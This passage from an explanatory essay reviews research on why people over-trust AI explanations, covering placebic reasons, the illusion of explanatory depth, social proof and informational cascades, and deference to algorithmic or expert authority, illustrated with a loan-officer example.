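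Receiving an explanation for a claim also appears to make people more confident in it. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found this effect. The added confidence is reasonable when the explanation contains evidence, but it becomes a problem when an explanation for a wrong decision raises confidence as much as an explanation for a right one.

### Reasons without content

"We declined your application because it did not meet our lending criteria" sounds like a reason but adds almost nothing to "we declined your application". Psychologists call such statements placebic, after the placebo, a pill with no active ingredient.

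The term goes back to an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). At a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason and told others either "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

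| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small requests, agreeing if they are given any reason. They consider the content of the reason only when the favour would take them some effort.

Popular accounts usually cite only the first row, which is based on very few people. Of the 15 people who heard the empty reason for a small favour, 14 agreed, compared with 9 of the 15 who heard no reason. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Gelman (2024) puts the standard error of this 33-point difference at 14 points. The standard error measures how far chance alone might move the result. The difference just passes the usual test of significance, but it is one of many comparisons the researchers could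 have made. Across small and large favours together, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points for the difference. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated parts of the experiment and did not reproduce the result. People at the photocopier agreed less often when they heard "because I don't want to wait" than when they heard "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the content. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular one that any reason will do.

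Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. In a laboratory study, 30 people used a prototype that recommended meals. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones and a third got real ones. The people with empty explanations reported about as much trust as those with real ones. But with about ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference. It also measured reported trust, not behaviour.

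Placebic explanations are therefore a plausible risk, though there is little direct evidence for it so far. If Langer and colleagues were right about effort, the risk would be greatest for people with little at stake in the individual case. A loan officer on her fortieth application of the day might accept "did not meet our lending criteria" without thinking, while the applicant, who wanted the £10,000, is more likely to notice that it doesn't explain why she was refused.

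### The feeling of understanding

People can also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how a device worked and rate their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the device exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or stories.

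Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. They gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of individual predictions and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants felt they understood the model, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested them.

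The loan officer could make the same mistake. After seeing "short job tenure" on 20 refusals, she may feel she knows how the model treats tenure. But each attribution describes one applicant, and doesn't show whether two years in a job would have been enough or whether tenure matters less for people with savings. She may not realize she doesn't know these things until a customer asks.

Koehler found that explaining why a claim is true makes people more confident in the claim, while Rozenblit and Keil found that explaining how something works makes people less confident that they understand it. Both effects can occur together. An officer who has just explained a refusal to a persistent customer could leave the meeting more certain that the refusal was right but less certain how the model reached it.

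### Effects on decisions

If explanations persuade people by their form, they should lead people to accept more advice, both good and bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Unlike in the used-car experiment, deferring more to the AI would not by itself raise their scores. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

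Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such results come from tasks in which checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. If people have to read a passage to answer a question, an explanation they can check only by reading the passage saves them no effort. On this view, people choose whether to over-rely on the AI by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer. They will check without a prompt that forces them to think first if the explanation makes checking easy enough.

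The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

The highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in the small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide and slow to solve without help. Written directions for the same routes ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In a version where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent.

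These results are good evidence that people will check an explanation when doing so is easy and worthwhile. But a highlighted route is an unusual kind of explanation because people can compare it with the maze. If the route crosses a wall, they can see that it is wrong, whatever led the AI to choose it. A loan officer can't check a list such as "short job tenure, high card balances" in the same way, because both facts can be true of the applicant even when the refusal is wrong.

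In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies in which people had to classify cases correctly. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the share of the comparison group that a typical person with explanations would outperform, assuming a normal distribution. An effect of zero would give 50%.

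| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 70% |
| AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 54% |
| AI advice alone, studies with low risk of bias | – | 0.05 | 52% |

The first row mostly reflects the value of the AI's advice, since the unaided group had neither advice nor explanations. The second row isolates the effect of the explanations, which is small. It may be smaller still, because studies with a high risk of bias reported larger effects, averaging 0.28. Without them, the overall effect falls to 0.07, which Haag could not distinguish from zero. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ reliably.

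The average could hide large gains in some tasks and losses in others, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect, but most of the variation Haag found came from five results. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the findings were fairly consistent, so large effects in either direction seem uncommon in the tasks researchers have studied. These findings concern only accuracy, and an explanation that doesn't help the officer classify applicants correctly might still help an applicant spot a wrong figure in her file.

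### Trust in place of checking

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated how explanations might produce automation bias. Their 200 participants saw an AI's answer as they judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so following the AI left them with 0.4 fewer correct answers out of 12.

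After the task, participants rated how clearly they could see the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found the reasoning clearer tended to rate the AI as more competent and more responsible, and people who gave it those higher ratings switched to wrong answers more often. When the researchers controlled for both ratings, people who found the reasoning clearer switched to wrong answers less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people scrutinise advice but also make them trust the AI and feel less responsible, and that the harm can outweigh the benefit.

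This is plausible, but the link to the explanations is weak. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The ratings also came after the decisions, so people who had followed the AI may have called it competent to justify what they had done. Participants who found the reasoning clear switched more often to both right and wrong answers, by almost exactly the same amount. That looks like a general willingness to follow the AI, similar to what Bansal and colleagues found.

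Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used eye tracking to study how explanations affected what people looked at. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them ward managers who draw up shift plans, reviewed six suggested plan changes with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions and any explanations was 18.8% without explanations and 23.7% with them, while the share spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Acceptance hardly changed. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 of the six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 of the six with them.

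Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as people relying on the explanation instead of checking the plan, and compare it to the effect of placebic explanations. Attention did shift away from the evidence the decision depended on, but any added text takes up a share of viewing time, and the total time spent on the plan did not reliably fall. "Reduction of overstaffing" also has some content, and experienced planners may have learned from it what to look for and so needed less time to check. The researchers did not report whether the accepted suggestions were good, so we cannot tell whether the checking was efficient or careless. With 16 people, they could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

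The staff mostly liked the explanations. Eleven found them meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the AI's advice, although the group had accepted almost as many suggestions without explanations.

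## Social proof: following what colleagues do

The loan officer also sees how her colleagues handle the AI's refusals. If nobody in the branch has overruled one for "short job tenure" since the spring, she may let the next one stand before reading the file. This is social proof, which means taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what is right to do, and it can make an explanation seem settled to someone who has never checked it.

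### Copying to be right and copying to avoid blame

Her colleagues may know something she doesn't. Perhaps one of them compared the tool's reasons with past defaults and found that they held up. But she may also copy them so that, if a decision turns out badly, she can say that everyone handles these cases the same way. Psychologists call it informational conformity when people copy others because those others may know more, and normative conformity when they do it to gain acceptance or avoid social penalties.

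*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes Asch's classic experiment, in which people did an easy visual task after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the group in 37% of trials. Because the task was easy, at least some of them probably conformed to avoid the discomfort of standing out.

The motives are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, but they respond to different changes. The officer would have no reason to copy her colleagues out of fear of blame if nobody could find out how she had decided, and no reason to copy them for information if she learned that they had never checked the tool either. A bank that publishes good evidence about its tool therefore helps staff who are unsure, but does little for staff who worry about being the odd one out.

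*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a computer simulation of people who can accept an AI's output without checking it. Some simulated people adjust their trust after seeing how the AI worked out for others, which is called social learning in the model. "Social proof" refers only to cases where seeing others accept the AI makes unchecked use feel normal. Social learning brought the population into agreement but did not by itself cause over-reliance, while social proof set off a cascade of unchecked use. The simulation assumes that people check less when they see others accept the AI, so it shows what would follow if real staff behaved that way.

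### How copying loses information

Even people who copy others only for information can all make the same mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains this with informational cascades. A cascade begins when a person should follow what she has seen others do, whatever her own information suggests.

Suppose the bank's officers decide one after another whether to trust a new explanation tool, which is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each officer tries it on a few files and forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. She can see what earlier officers decided but not what their tests showed. She picks the more likely answer, or tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

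The first officer has only her own impression, so she is right 70% of the time. If the second officer's impression agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Both officers therefore choose correctly with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 59.5%. Both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they choose differently.

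Now suppose both accepted the tool and the third officer's own tests went badly. The two acceptances favour a sound tool by 59.5 to 19.5, or about 3 to 1, and her tests count against it by 7 to 3. Together they still leave a 57% chance that the tool is sound, so she accepts it. She would also have accepted it if her tests had gone well, so the fourth officer learns nothing from her choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

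If the first two officers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Successive pairs can't keep cancelling out for long, as the table shows.

| Officers who have decided | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Long run | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

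About one cascade in four is wrong. Even with ten colleagues to learn from, the eleventh officer is right only 75% of the time, slightly better than the 70% she would manage alone. If eleven officers had compared their test results and gone with the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time. They fell short of that because they stopped passing on their own results once they started copying.

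Outsiders can easily misread a cascade. Suppose 20 officers in a row accept the tool. If each had judged it independently, the odds in favor of its being sound would be about 23 million to 1. In a cascade, the odds are still only 3 to 1, because the last 18 acceptances add no evidence to the first two.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on weak evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why mass behaviour can change so suddenly. If an officer's own tests went badly and a colleague tells her that his also went badly, the odds fall to about 0.6 to 1 and she should reject the tool, even though 20 people have accepted it.

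Real officers talk to each other and eventually see some results, so they should do better than the officers in the model. But the model leaves out the fear of blame. An officer who has worked out that the tool is probably unsound might still go along with the other 20 to avoid blame, which would make the cascade harder to break.

### What happens when people hear that others use an algorithm

In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), participants solved timed mazes and could pay for help from an imperfect algorithm. The researchers varied what they told participants about it. Hearing that others had used the algorithm affected adoption more than hearing how accurate it was.

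This can be rational, because other people's willingness to pay for an algorithm is evidence that it is worth having. Whether that evidence should outweigh evidence of the algorithm's failures depends on the figures, but someone might reasonably be more impressed to hear that most people bought it than to hear that it often fails.

Alexander and colleagues also took physiological measurements while people worked. Participants who had heard about other people's use of the algorithm were more mentally engaged and did better on the mazes than those who adopted it without any information about it. The simulation assumes the opposite, that seeing others accept an AI makes people less careful. However, the maze-solvers had paid for help they knew was imperfect and could see whether they were getting out, feedback that a loan officer doesn't get.

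Judek (2024), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, ran a simpler test with 254 people recruited online. They forecast a company's share price over ten periods, using the price of a closely related share. Before starting, they chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own forecasts or of an algorithm's. Everyone learned that the algorithm had come within 10% of the true price in six cases out of ten. Half also heard that few earlier participants had used it, and the other half heard that many had.

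Among participants who heard that few people had used the algorithm, 52.0% chose it, compared with 65.4% of those who heard that many had. The difference is 13 percentage points, though with a sample this size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25. The experiment had no group without social information, so it can't show whether the high figure attracted people or the low one put them off. Judek reports that the effect came mainly from women, but the difference in effect between women and men could easily be due to chance.

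Following the majority helped here when the majority used the algorithm, because the algorithm's forecasts were wrong by 8.6% on average, compared with 18.5% for people who used their own forecasts.

But the adoption rates were not evidence of the algorithm's quality. Judek had run a preliminary survey of 29 people and split them by how much they liked dealing with technology. In the half that liked it more, 36% had used the algorithm, and in the other half 71% had. These became the "low" and "high" adoption rates, both true and both for the same algorithm. An employer keen to see staff adopt a tool could similarly cite a true but unrepresentative figure from a department where many people use it.

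Both experiments concern the choice to use an algorithm, so they are only indirect evidence about its explanations.

### Regret and blame

If people copy to avoid blame, they should regret a bad outcome more when they reached it in an unusual way. Bogard and Shu (2022) found this in experiments with medical and sports decisions, where going against the usual way of deciding increased regret more than using an algorithm did. When using the algorithm was the norm, people preferred it, reversing algorithm aversion.

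Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, adapted the design to an office. They asked 245 UK residents to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. The newcomer could use an AI tool or ask a senior analyst, and had noticed which of these the manager or the other staff usually chose. The story then stated which one the newcomer chose, and in every version the client disliked the report. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 5. The averages below combine the manager and colleague versions.

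| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer used the AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Newcomer asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Kornowicz and colleagues estimate that going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points and using the AI raised it by 0.89. The norm made using the AI less regrettable but did not reverse the aversion, whereas in Bogard and Shu's experiments it did. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the higher stakes in medicine and sport, or from how each team measured regret.

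The table also shows that using the AI when others didn't added about 0.4 points of regret, while asking the analyst when others used the AI added only 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. So people felt exposed when they were the only one using AI, but there is little sign that being the only one not using it had the same effect.

The loan officer may still fear regret if she overrules the AI on her own judgement, because she has no one to share the blame with. The newcomer who avoided the AI had asked a senior analyst, and participants in an AI-using office often blamed that analyst in their written answers. Kornowicz and colleagues also found that people blamed technology less than they blamed humans, and they argue that this left participants who had used the AI with more regret.

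The researchers had expected a norm set by a manager to produce more regret than one set by colleagues. It produced 0.16 points more, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two sources matter equally, because the data are compatible with anything from no difference to one of about 0.36 points, which would be larger than the effect of breaking the norm. The estimate also averages over people who followed the norm and people who broke it, so it doesn't isolate the regret caused by defying a manager. The manager in the story only set an example and didn't tell anyone what to do.

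### The Tapestry experiment

Allocators at Tapestry, a New York fashion company whose brands include Coach and Kate Spade, decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out, which retailers call a stockout. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when the allocators got recommendations from two different models.

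For half the decisions, the recommendation came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which anyone could follow. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and that allocators could not easily interpret. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements, according to Brown's article for the business school MIT Sloan, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

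The allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't understand than from the simple one they could, and this led to better results. Where the two models performed about equally well, allocators who overruled the simple one had more stockouts, sold fewer items and brought in less revenue.

To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. They drew two ideas from the interviews.

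They call one of them overconfident troubleshooting, in which a person rejects a recommendation from an interpretable algorithm because she overestimates how well she understands what is going on. In an invented example, a store sells 10, 12 and then 20 handbags in three weeks, and a model that gives more weight to recent weeks recommends sending 16. The allocator can see that the last week raised the figure. She remembers a promotion that week, decides the 20 was a fluke and sends 12. She might be right, but if the promotion also brought in new customers, the store will run out.

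According to Brown, the interviews showed that allocators constructed such stories about how the inputs had produced the output, and then overruled the model. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that here it led to lost sales. It also fits the lending experiment by Bauer and colleagues, where people who had seen explanations overruled correct predictions because they thought they understood competitive borrowers.

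The other idea is social proofing the algorithm, which means including respected peers in developing and testing it. The allocators could not question the machine-learning model's reasoning, but they knew that colleagues with the same experience had helped build and test it. DeStefano and colleagues suggest that knowing this reassured the allocators when they were very uncertain.

The experiment did not test that suggestion. It compared a simple model with a complex one that also had more data and the involvement of peers, and any of these differences could have raised acceptance. For example, an allocator who knows that a model ignores holidays has an obvious reason to correct it in December, but not if the model includes them. To isolate social proof, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same model and tell only some that colleagues had helped to build it. Doing this with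 both models would also have shown whether peer involvement matters more when people can't follow the reasoning.

The case for social proof therefore rests on the interviews. They are useful evidence, since allocators know things about their work that sales figures don't show, but people are not always right about why they trusted something. In the abstract of their working paper, the researchers say only that involving peers "may" make acceptance more likely, but in a passage that Brown quotes, they present the combination of peer involvement and an uninterpretable model as the cause. The evidence supports only the abstract's more cautious claim.

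If the allocators did rely on their peers, they may have been right to do so. Colleagues who test a model on real stores add information of their own, as the first officers in the cascade did, while colleagues who only use it may be copying others. The testing is stronger evidence if the testers could have stopped a bad model than if they had only attended a few meetings about it.

The allocators compared a model they could work out for themselves with one they couldn't. The experiment did not include a complex model accompanied by explanations, so it goes too far to treat the result as a warning against explaining AI to staff, as people often do.

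### When several AIs agree

An officer could also ask several AIs about the same applicant, and their agreement might persuade her as agreement among colleagues does. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this in a Japanese-language experiment with 348 people. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They answered, read the verdicts and written explanations of one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again.

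Having three AIs instead of one raised average accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%. It made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Having five instead of one did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

Whether the AIs agreed with each other mattered more. The table covers cases where people saw three AIs and their own first answer differed from the majority's. The ranges show the averages across the three tasks.

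| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, majority right: person switched | 54–90% | 31–46% |
| Person right, majority wrong: person held firm | 21–42% | 60–75% |

Most people who started with the right answer gave it up when all the AIs were wrong, but most kept it when just one AI disagreed with the others. With five AIs, one disagreeing AI also reduced switching in the reoffending task (from 67% to 38%) and the dating task (from 65% to 42%), though the drop in the income task could have been chance. When the AIs split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

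Much of the response to unanimity that Tsuchiya and Baba describe as over-reliance was sensible. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time and a two-to-one verdict only 70%, so people should switch more readily when all three agree. The response also didn't hurt people overall. When they had initially disagreed with the AIs, their final answers were right 53–57% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 47–51% if the AIs were split.

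But the AIs were not independent. The researchers had trained them all on the same 500 cases, so they would tend to share mistakes, as would three credit models from different suppliers trained on the same lending records. The models don't copy each other as people in a cascade do, but three matching verdicts can still provide little more evidence than one.

Participants seem to have followed the AIs mainly because they thought the majority was likely to be right. Their average ratings of how much pressure they felt were low, ranging from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of nine groups, which could easily be a coincidence. A few wrote that they felt they had to go along, while others described counting votes. In a further study, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance.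 This makes sense if normative conformity comes from a fear of what others will think, since disagreeing with software doesn't hurt anyone's standing at work.

### Making colleagues' reasons visible

In the cascade model, the officers go wrong because they see each other's decisions but not the reasons behind them. Social transparency, described in *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024), is a possible remedy. The system attaches notes to an AI's output that record who did what with it, when and why, and every user can read them.

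In their example, an AI tool suggests a price for a software salesman called Aziz to offer a client. The tool's explanation lists the factors behind the price: his sales quota, what other clients pay and the company's costs. Aziz offers that price, but the client finds it too high and walks out. With social transparency, he would have seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price, and that Jess, a director, had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic.

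He could not have learned about those cuts from any feature attribution if the model had no data on them. Similarly, a colleague of the loan officer might have noted that the town's largest employer closed in March, and that many reliable people there have been in their jobs for only a few months. That would help her judge the refusal much more than a more precise weight for job tenure would.

Ehsan and Riedl cite a study of people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and health care. It found that notes of this kind helped people judge how far to trust the AI, gave them grounds to contest its output and helped colleagues act together. These results are promising, but to show that the notes improve decisions, a study would need to compare people with and without them on cases where the right answer is known.

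The 65% figure is also the sort of information that starts a cascade. Perhaps the first two salespeople rejected the price for good reasons and many of the others followed them, but Aziz can't tell from the percentage. Jess's note is more useful because it gives him a reason he can check against his own client, who may not have had any budget cuts.

If everyone honestly recorded what they knew, the notes would work like the eleven officers comparing their test results. But an officer who has copied her colleagues is unlikely to write "I did what the others did". She will probably look at the tool's explanation and write "short job tenure". The next officer then finds a dozen notes that give the same reason and look like separate judgements. Writing the note may also persuade its author, since people who explain a claim tend to become more confident that it is true.

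The dates help a little, because a reader can see which notes came first and give less weight to later ones that repeat them. But the names could make matters worse. An officer who is nervous about standing out may be less willing to disagree if her name will stay on the screen beside her note. And because Jess is a director, some of Aziz's colleagues may follow her example without asking whether her reason applies to their clients.

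## Authority: trusting an explanation because of its source

The authority heuristic means accepting a claim because of the standing of its source. A salesman uses it when he follows Jess's example just because she is a director. Nobody can do without it entirely. A loan officer who checked everything herself, for example, would get through very few files.

When the officer reads in the tool that short job tenure led to a refusal, several things can give that reason authority. Her manager, who has worked in lending for 20 years, may say it is right. A regulator may have approved the model. The officer may consider a machine objective because it has no moods or favourites. The screen may also show the contribution of job tenure as 6.02 percentage points, which looks carefully measured.

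### A track record on cases like this one

Deferring to a source is reasonable when it has a good record on the kind of case in question. Suppose the bank checks its model against 1,000 past loans, 900 to employees and 100 to self-employed borrowers. The model was right about 837 of the employees (93%) but only 60 of the self-employed (60%), which makes 897 overall (about 90%). An officer who is right 75% of the time with both groups should defer to the model on employees and trust her own judgment on the self-employed, but she can't learn that from the overall figure.

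A source's track record also has to be in the relevant skill. Those 1,000 loans show how well the model predicts repayment, but not whether the explanation tool, which is separate software, correctly reports what the model relied on. Likewise, the manager has learned a lot about borrowers in 20 years, but probably nothing about what this model computes. Her opinion of the tool's reasons deserves extra weight if she has tested them, but not just because she is the manager.

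According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), several experiments have found that people rely more on systems when they have heard or seen that those systems are accurate. Often, though, people have no track record to go on and know only who or what the advice came from.

### Advice with an algorithm's name on it

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested how much that label matters. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, saw some advice and estimated again. The researchers measured weight on advice, or how far a person moves from the first answer towards the advice. Someone who starts at 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and ends at 153 has moved 10 of the 20 pounds, which is 50%.

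Everyone in an experiment by Logg and colleagues saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the correct answer. Some people read that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. The researchers then repeated the comparison with forecasts of songs' chart positions and of how attractive one stranger would find another.

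| Average weight on advice | Labelled as people's | Labelled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Man's weight | 30% | 45% |
| Song's chart position | 21% | 37% |
| Romantic attraction | 26% | 38% |

They call this preference algorithm appreciation. The 119 fellow researchers who tried to predict the result for romantic attraction expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

Participants deferred too little to the advice, rather than too much. In a further experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. According to Logg and colleagues, the most accurate policy would have been to move 50% of the way towards the single person's estimate and 100% of the way towards the algorithm's. People moved 24% and 34%, so they gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but their shortfall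 was larger for the algorithm.

The preference for algorithms was also weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

Experts responded differently. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 lay people the weight task and three forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The lay people again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's.

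The evidence that these experts resisted advice is stronger than the evidence that resisting it hurt their accuracy. The accuracy result depends on three events, and the advice gave one of them only a 12% chance, though it did happen. With different questions, ignoring the advice might have made the experts more accurate.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found a similar preference when people counted crowds in photographs. They labelled the advice as either the average guess of 5,000 people or the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images. In the first of three experiments, the algorithm label raised the weight people gave the advice by about 11 percentage points, and by nearly 4 more on harder photographs. In the third, half the advice was double the true number. People noticed the errors and gave the bad advice less weight,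 by 11 points when it was credited to the crowd and by more than 14 when it was credited to the algorithm.

### When the preference reverses

Newer research shows that the algorithm label can also put people off. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

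Guessing a stranger's weight meets both conditions. A loan decision may meet them for the officer, who wants an accurate estimate of risk, but not for the applicant, who wants someone to consider her circumstances. Telling both of them that "our AI model assessed this application" could therefore reassure the officer and annoy the applicant.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 people ethical dilemmas from a *New York Times* column. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred a human adviser to an AI in 72.6% of cases. A second group also read advice from GPT-4 and from the columnist, a philosophy professor, with the sources named, and preferred the professor's advice in 53.2% of cases. A third group read the same advice without the sources named and preferred the professor's in 46.3% of cases.

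The large drop from 72.6% is hard to interpret, because the first group said whose advice they would want and the others said which text was more useful. The second and third groups differed only in whether they saw the names, so seeing the names raised the human expert's share by about 7 percentage points. This effect is modest and in the opposite direction to the one Logg and colleagues found.

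Trusting a source more does not always mean acting on what it recommends. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some received no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, by almost a full standard deviation on each. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

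The AI may have been rated higher because it wrote more and justified its recommendations more often, rather than because people saw it as an authority. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. The extra trust also could not have changed much, because when advisers suggested a sum, the AI suggested about £37 and the humans about £36.

### Physicians who marked AI advice down and followed it anyway

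A gap between opinion and behaviour also appeared in a study of physicians. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 265 physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with advice. Of these physicians, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine and had less training in reading X-rays. Human experts produced all the advice and deliberately made it wrong in two of each physician's eight cases. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

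The radiologists rated the same advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The AI label lowered their ratings about half as much as wrong advice did. The other physicians' ratings did not differ reliably between the labels, and they marked wrong advice down much less than the radiologists did.

The label had no significant effect on anyone's diagnoses, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. The table shows how physicians did on the two cases with wrong advice.

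| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses wrong | 28% | 42% |
| One wrong, one right | 44% | 41% |
| Both diagnoses right | 28% | 17% |

Gaube and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on advice from any source. Some of it surely was, but nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made on their own. Either way, a hospital that surveyed its radiologists would have found them sceptical of AI and might have wrongly concluded that its errors wouldn't mislead them.

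*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports a similar pattern in acceptance times. Participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often.

The radiologists' low opinion of AI advice did not reappear in a follow-up, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues' *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), in which all the advice was correct. Radiologists' ratings of advice with and without the AI label differed by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, and they were 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnosis when the advice had the label. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher, but the difference in the results is far too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason for the change is that the AI in the first study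 sometimes gave wrong advice, and people may judge a machine more harshly than a person for errors, as in the crowd-counting experiment.

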